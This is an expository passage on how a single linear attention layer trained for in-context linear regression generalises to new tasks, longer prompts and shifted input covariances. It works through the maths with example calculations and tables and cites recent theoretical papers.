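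Other recent analyses also use special initialisations. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the convergence result to softmax attention with long enough prompts, using the same pattern of zero weights and a small enough initialisation. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) initialises the key and query matrices as small multiples of the identity, which keeps their eigenvectors fixed throughout training.

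### New tasks and new queries

The trained layer predicts well on new task vectors because its output is linear in the labels. Multiplying a task vector w by 100 multiplies both the labels and the predictions by 100, so the relative error doesn't change, even if w is now much longer than any task vector in training. When Λ = I, the direction of w doesn't affect the relative error either.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that, even when the labels don't come from a linear function, the error approaches that of the best linear predictor as the training and test prompts grow. Independent noise in the labels averages out. For labels y = x³ with a single input of variance 1, the best linear predictor is 3x, and the layer's prediction approaches 3x_q.

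This robustness depends on training tasks that cover all directions. If instead Λ = I and the training task vectors come from a Gaussian on an r-dimensional subspace, the same minimisation gives P = 1/(1 + (r + 1)/N) on the subspace and 0 outside it. For r = 5 and N = 40, the layer multiplies the part of a task inside the subspace by 0.87 and the rest by 0, so it predicts 0 for a task perpendicular to the subspace. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, likewise find that test error depends on the angle between training and test tasks when the training tasks come from a single Gaussian. If the training tasks come from a union of subspaces, the model can generalise to all angles, including tasks that had zero probability in training.

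The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples. For a long test prompt, the prediction is approximately x_qᵀΓ⁻¹Λw. When N is large, Γ⁻¹Λ is close to the identity, so the prediction is accurate for any query independent of the examples. For smaller N, the accuracy depends on the query's direction. In the example with four eigenvalues and N = 31, the layer predicts 0.90 times the correct value for queries along the strongest direction but only 0.74 times along the weakest.

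Short test prompts are another limitation. If Λ = I and the prompt has fewer than d examples, some directions are perpendicular to all the example inputs, and the layer predicts 0 for any query in such a direction.

### Longer test prompts

For Λ = I, input dimension d = 20 and training prompts of N = 40 examples, Γ = (1 + 1/40 + 20/40) I = (1 + 21/40) I = 1.525 I. Its inverse matches the factor (1 + (d + 1)/N)⁻¹ that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett state for identity covariance. The learned weights therefore multiply the one-step estimate of w by 1/1.525, or about 0.66.

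This shrinkage is optimal at the training length. The one-step estimate is correct on average, but its variance is ‖w‖²(d + 1)/N, so a smaller multiple has a lower expected error. On a test prompt with M examples, the variance changes to ‖w‖²(d + 1)/M while the factor stays at 0.66. As a share of the label variance, the expected squared error is

(1 − 0.656)² + 0.656² × 21/M.

| Test examples M | Error after training at N = 40 | Error with the best factor for that M |
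|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.12 | 0 |

More test examples therefore reduce the error, but not below 0.12. Even with an unlimited prompt, the layer predicts only 66% of the correct value. Ordinary least squares would recover w exactly from 20 linearly independent examples, since the labels contain no noise. Training on longer prompts lowers the limit to 0.03 for N = 100 and 0.0025 for N = 400. In general, the error is at most of order 1/M + 1/N².

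These calculations assume that the layer divides by the number of examples in the current prompt. If it kept dividing by 40 on a prompt of 400 examples, its predictions would be about 6.6 times too large and the error would be 33 times the label variance. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) attributes linear attention's trouble with longer prompts to this need for explicit rescaling. Softmax weights always sum to 1, and in the paper's experiments, softmax attention generalised to sequences longer than those in training.

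Dividing by the length helps only if the target behaves like an average. *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) proves for normalised linear attention that the error stays bounded when the target is the mean of the inputs but grows quadratically when the target is their sum or the sequence length. A model trained to output lengths of up to 40 predicts 20.5, so its squared error at length 100 is about 6,300. Regression is closer to the case of the mean, because the average of y_i x_i converges as the prompt grows.

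Additional examples also help less if they resemble earlier ones. If a prompt of 80 examples consists of 40 distinct examples that each appear twice, the average is the same as for those 40 alone, so the error is 0.34 instead of 0.23. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* extends the theory of linear attention to prompts with sequentially correlated examples.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained larger transformers, with the GPT-2 architecture, on regression with d = 20 and prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. The models' error rose sharply once test prompts exceeded the training length. The researchers suspect the cause is GPT-2's positional encodings, learned vectors that mark each place in the sequence. Training never updates the vectors for places beyond the training length, so they keep their random starting values. The linear attention layer has no such encodings.

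### Inputs with a different covariance

If the test inputs have covariance Λ_new, the prediction for a long prompt approaches x_qᵀΓ⁻¹Λ_new w. The matrix Γ⁻¹ approximately cancels the training covariance, but it is fixed after training and cannot adapt to a new one. Least squares avoids this problem because it inverts the covariance of the examples in the prompt.

For the layer with d = 20 and N = 40, multiplying the covariance by a constant has the following effect with unlimited test examples:

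| Test covariance | Prediction divided by correct value | Error as a share of label variance |
|---|---|---|
| I/4 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| I (as in training) | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 2I | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| 4I | 2.62 | 2.6 |
| 9I | 5.90 | 24 |

Doubling the covariance slightly reduces the relative error because it happens to offset the shrinkage. When the covariance is 4I or 9I, the layer does worse than always predicting 0, which would give a relative error of 1.

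Varying the covariance during training doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also prove convergence for random diagonal covariances, under a similar condition on the initialisation, but the solution still applies one fixed matrix to every prompt. Suppose each input variance λ is drawn independently from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and all prompts are very long. The optimal factor is then E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3. The layer multiplies each input's correct contribution by λ/3, so the contribution is right only when λ = 3.

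Training on varied covariances still reduces the expected squared error on these prompts, from 3 times the label variance for a layer trained at Λ = I to 1/3 of the label variance. But the remaining error is the minimum for this architecture, so no other starting weights or training method could reduce it.

The GPT-2 models were more flexible. Those trained at identity covariance also worked on random covariances of moderate size but failed when these were multiplied by 4 or 9. Training on random covariances improved results on high-variance prompts, though the models still did not match least squares at a factor of 9.
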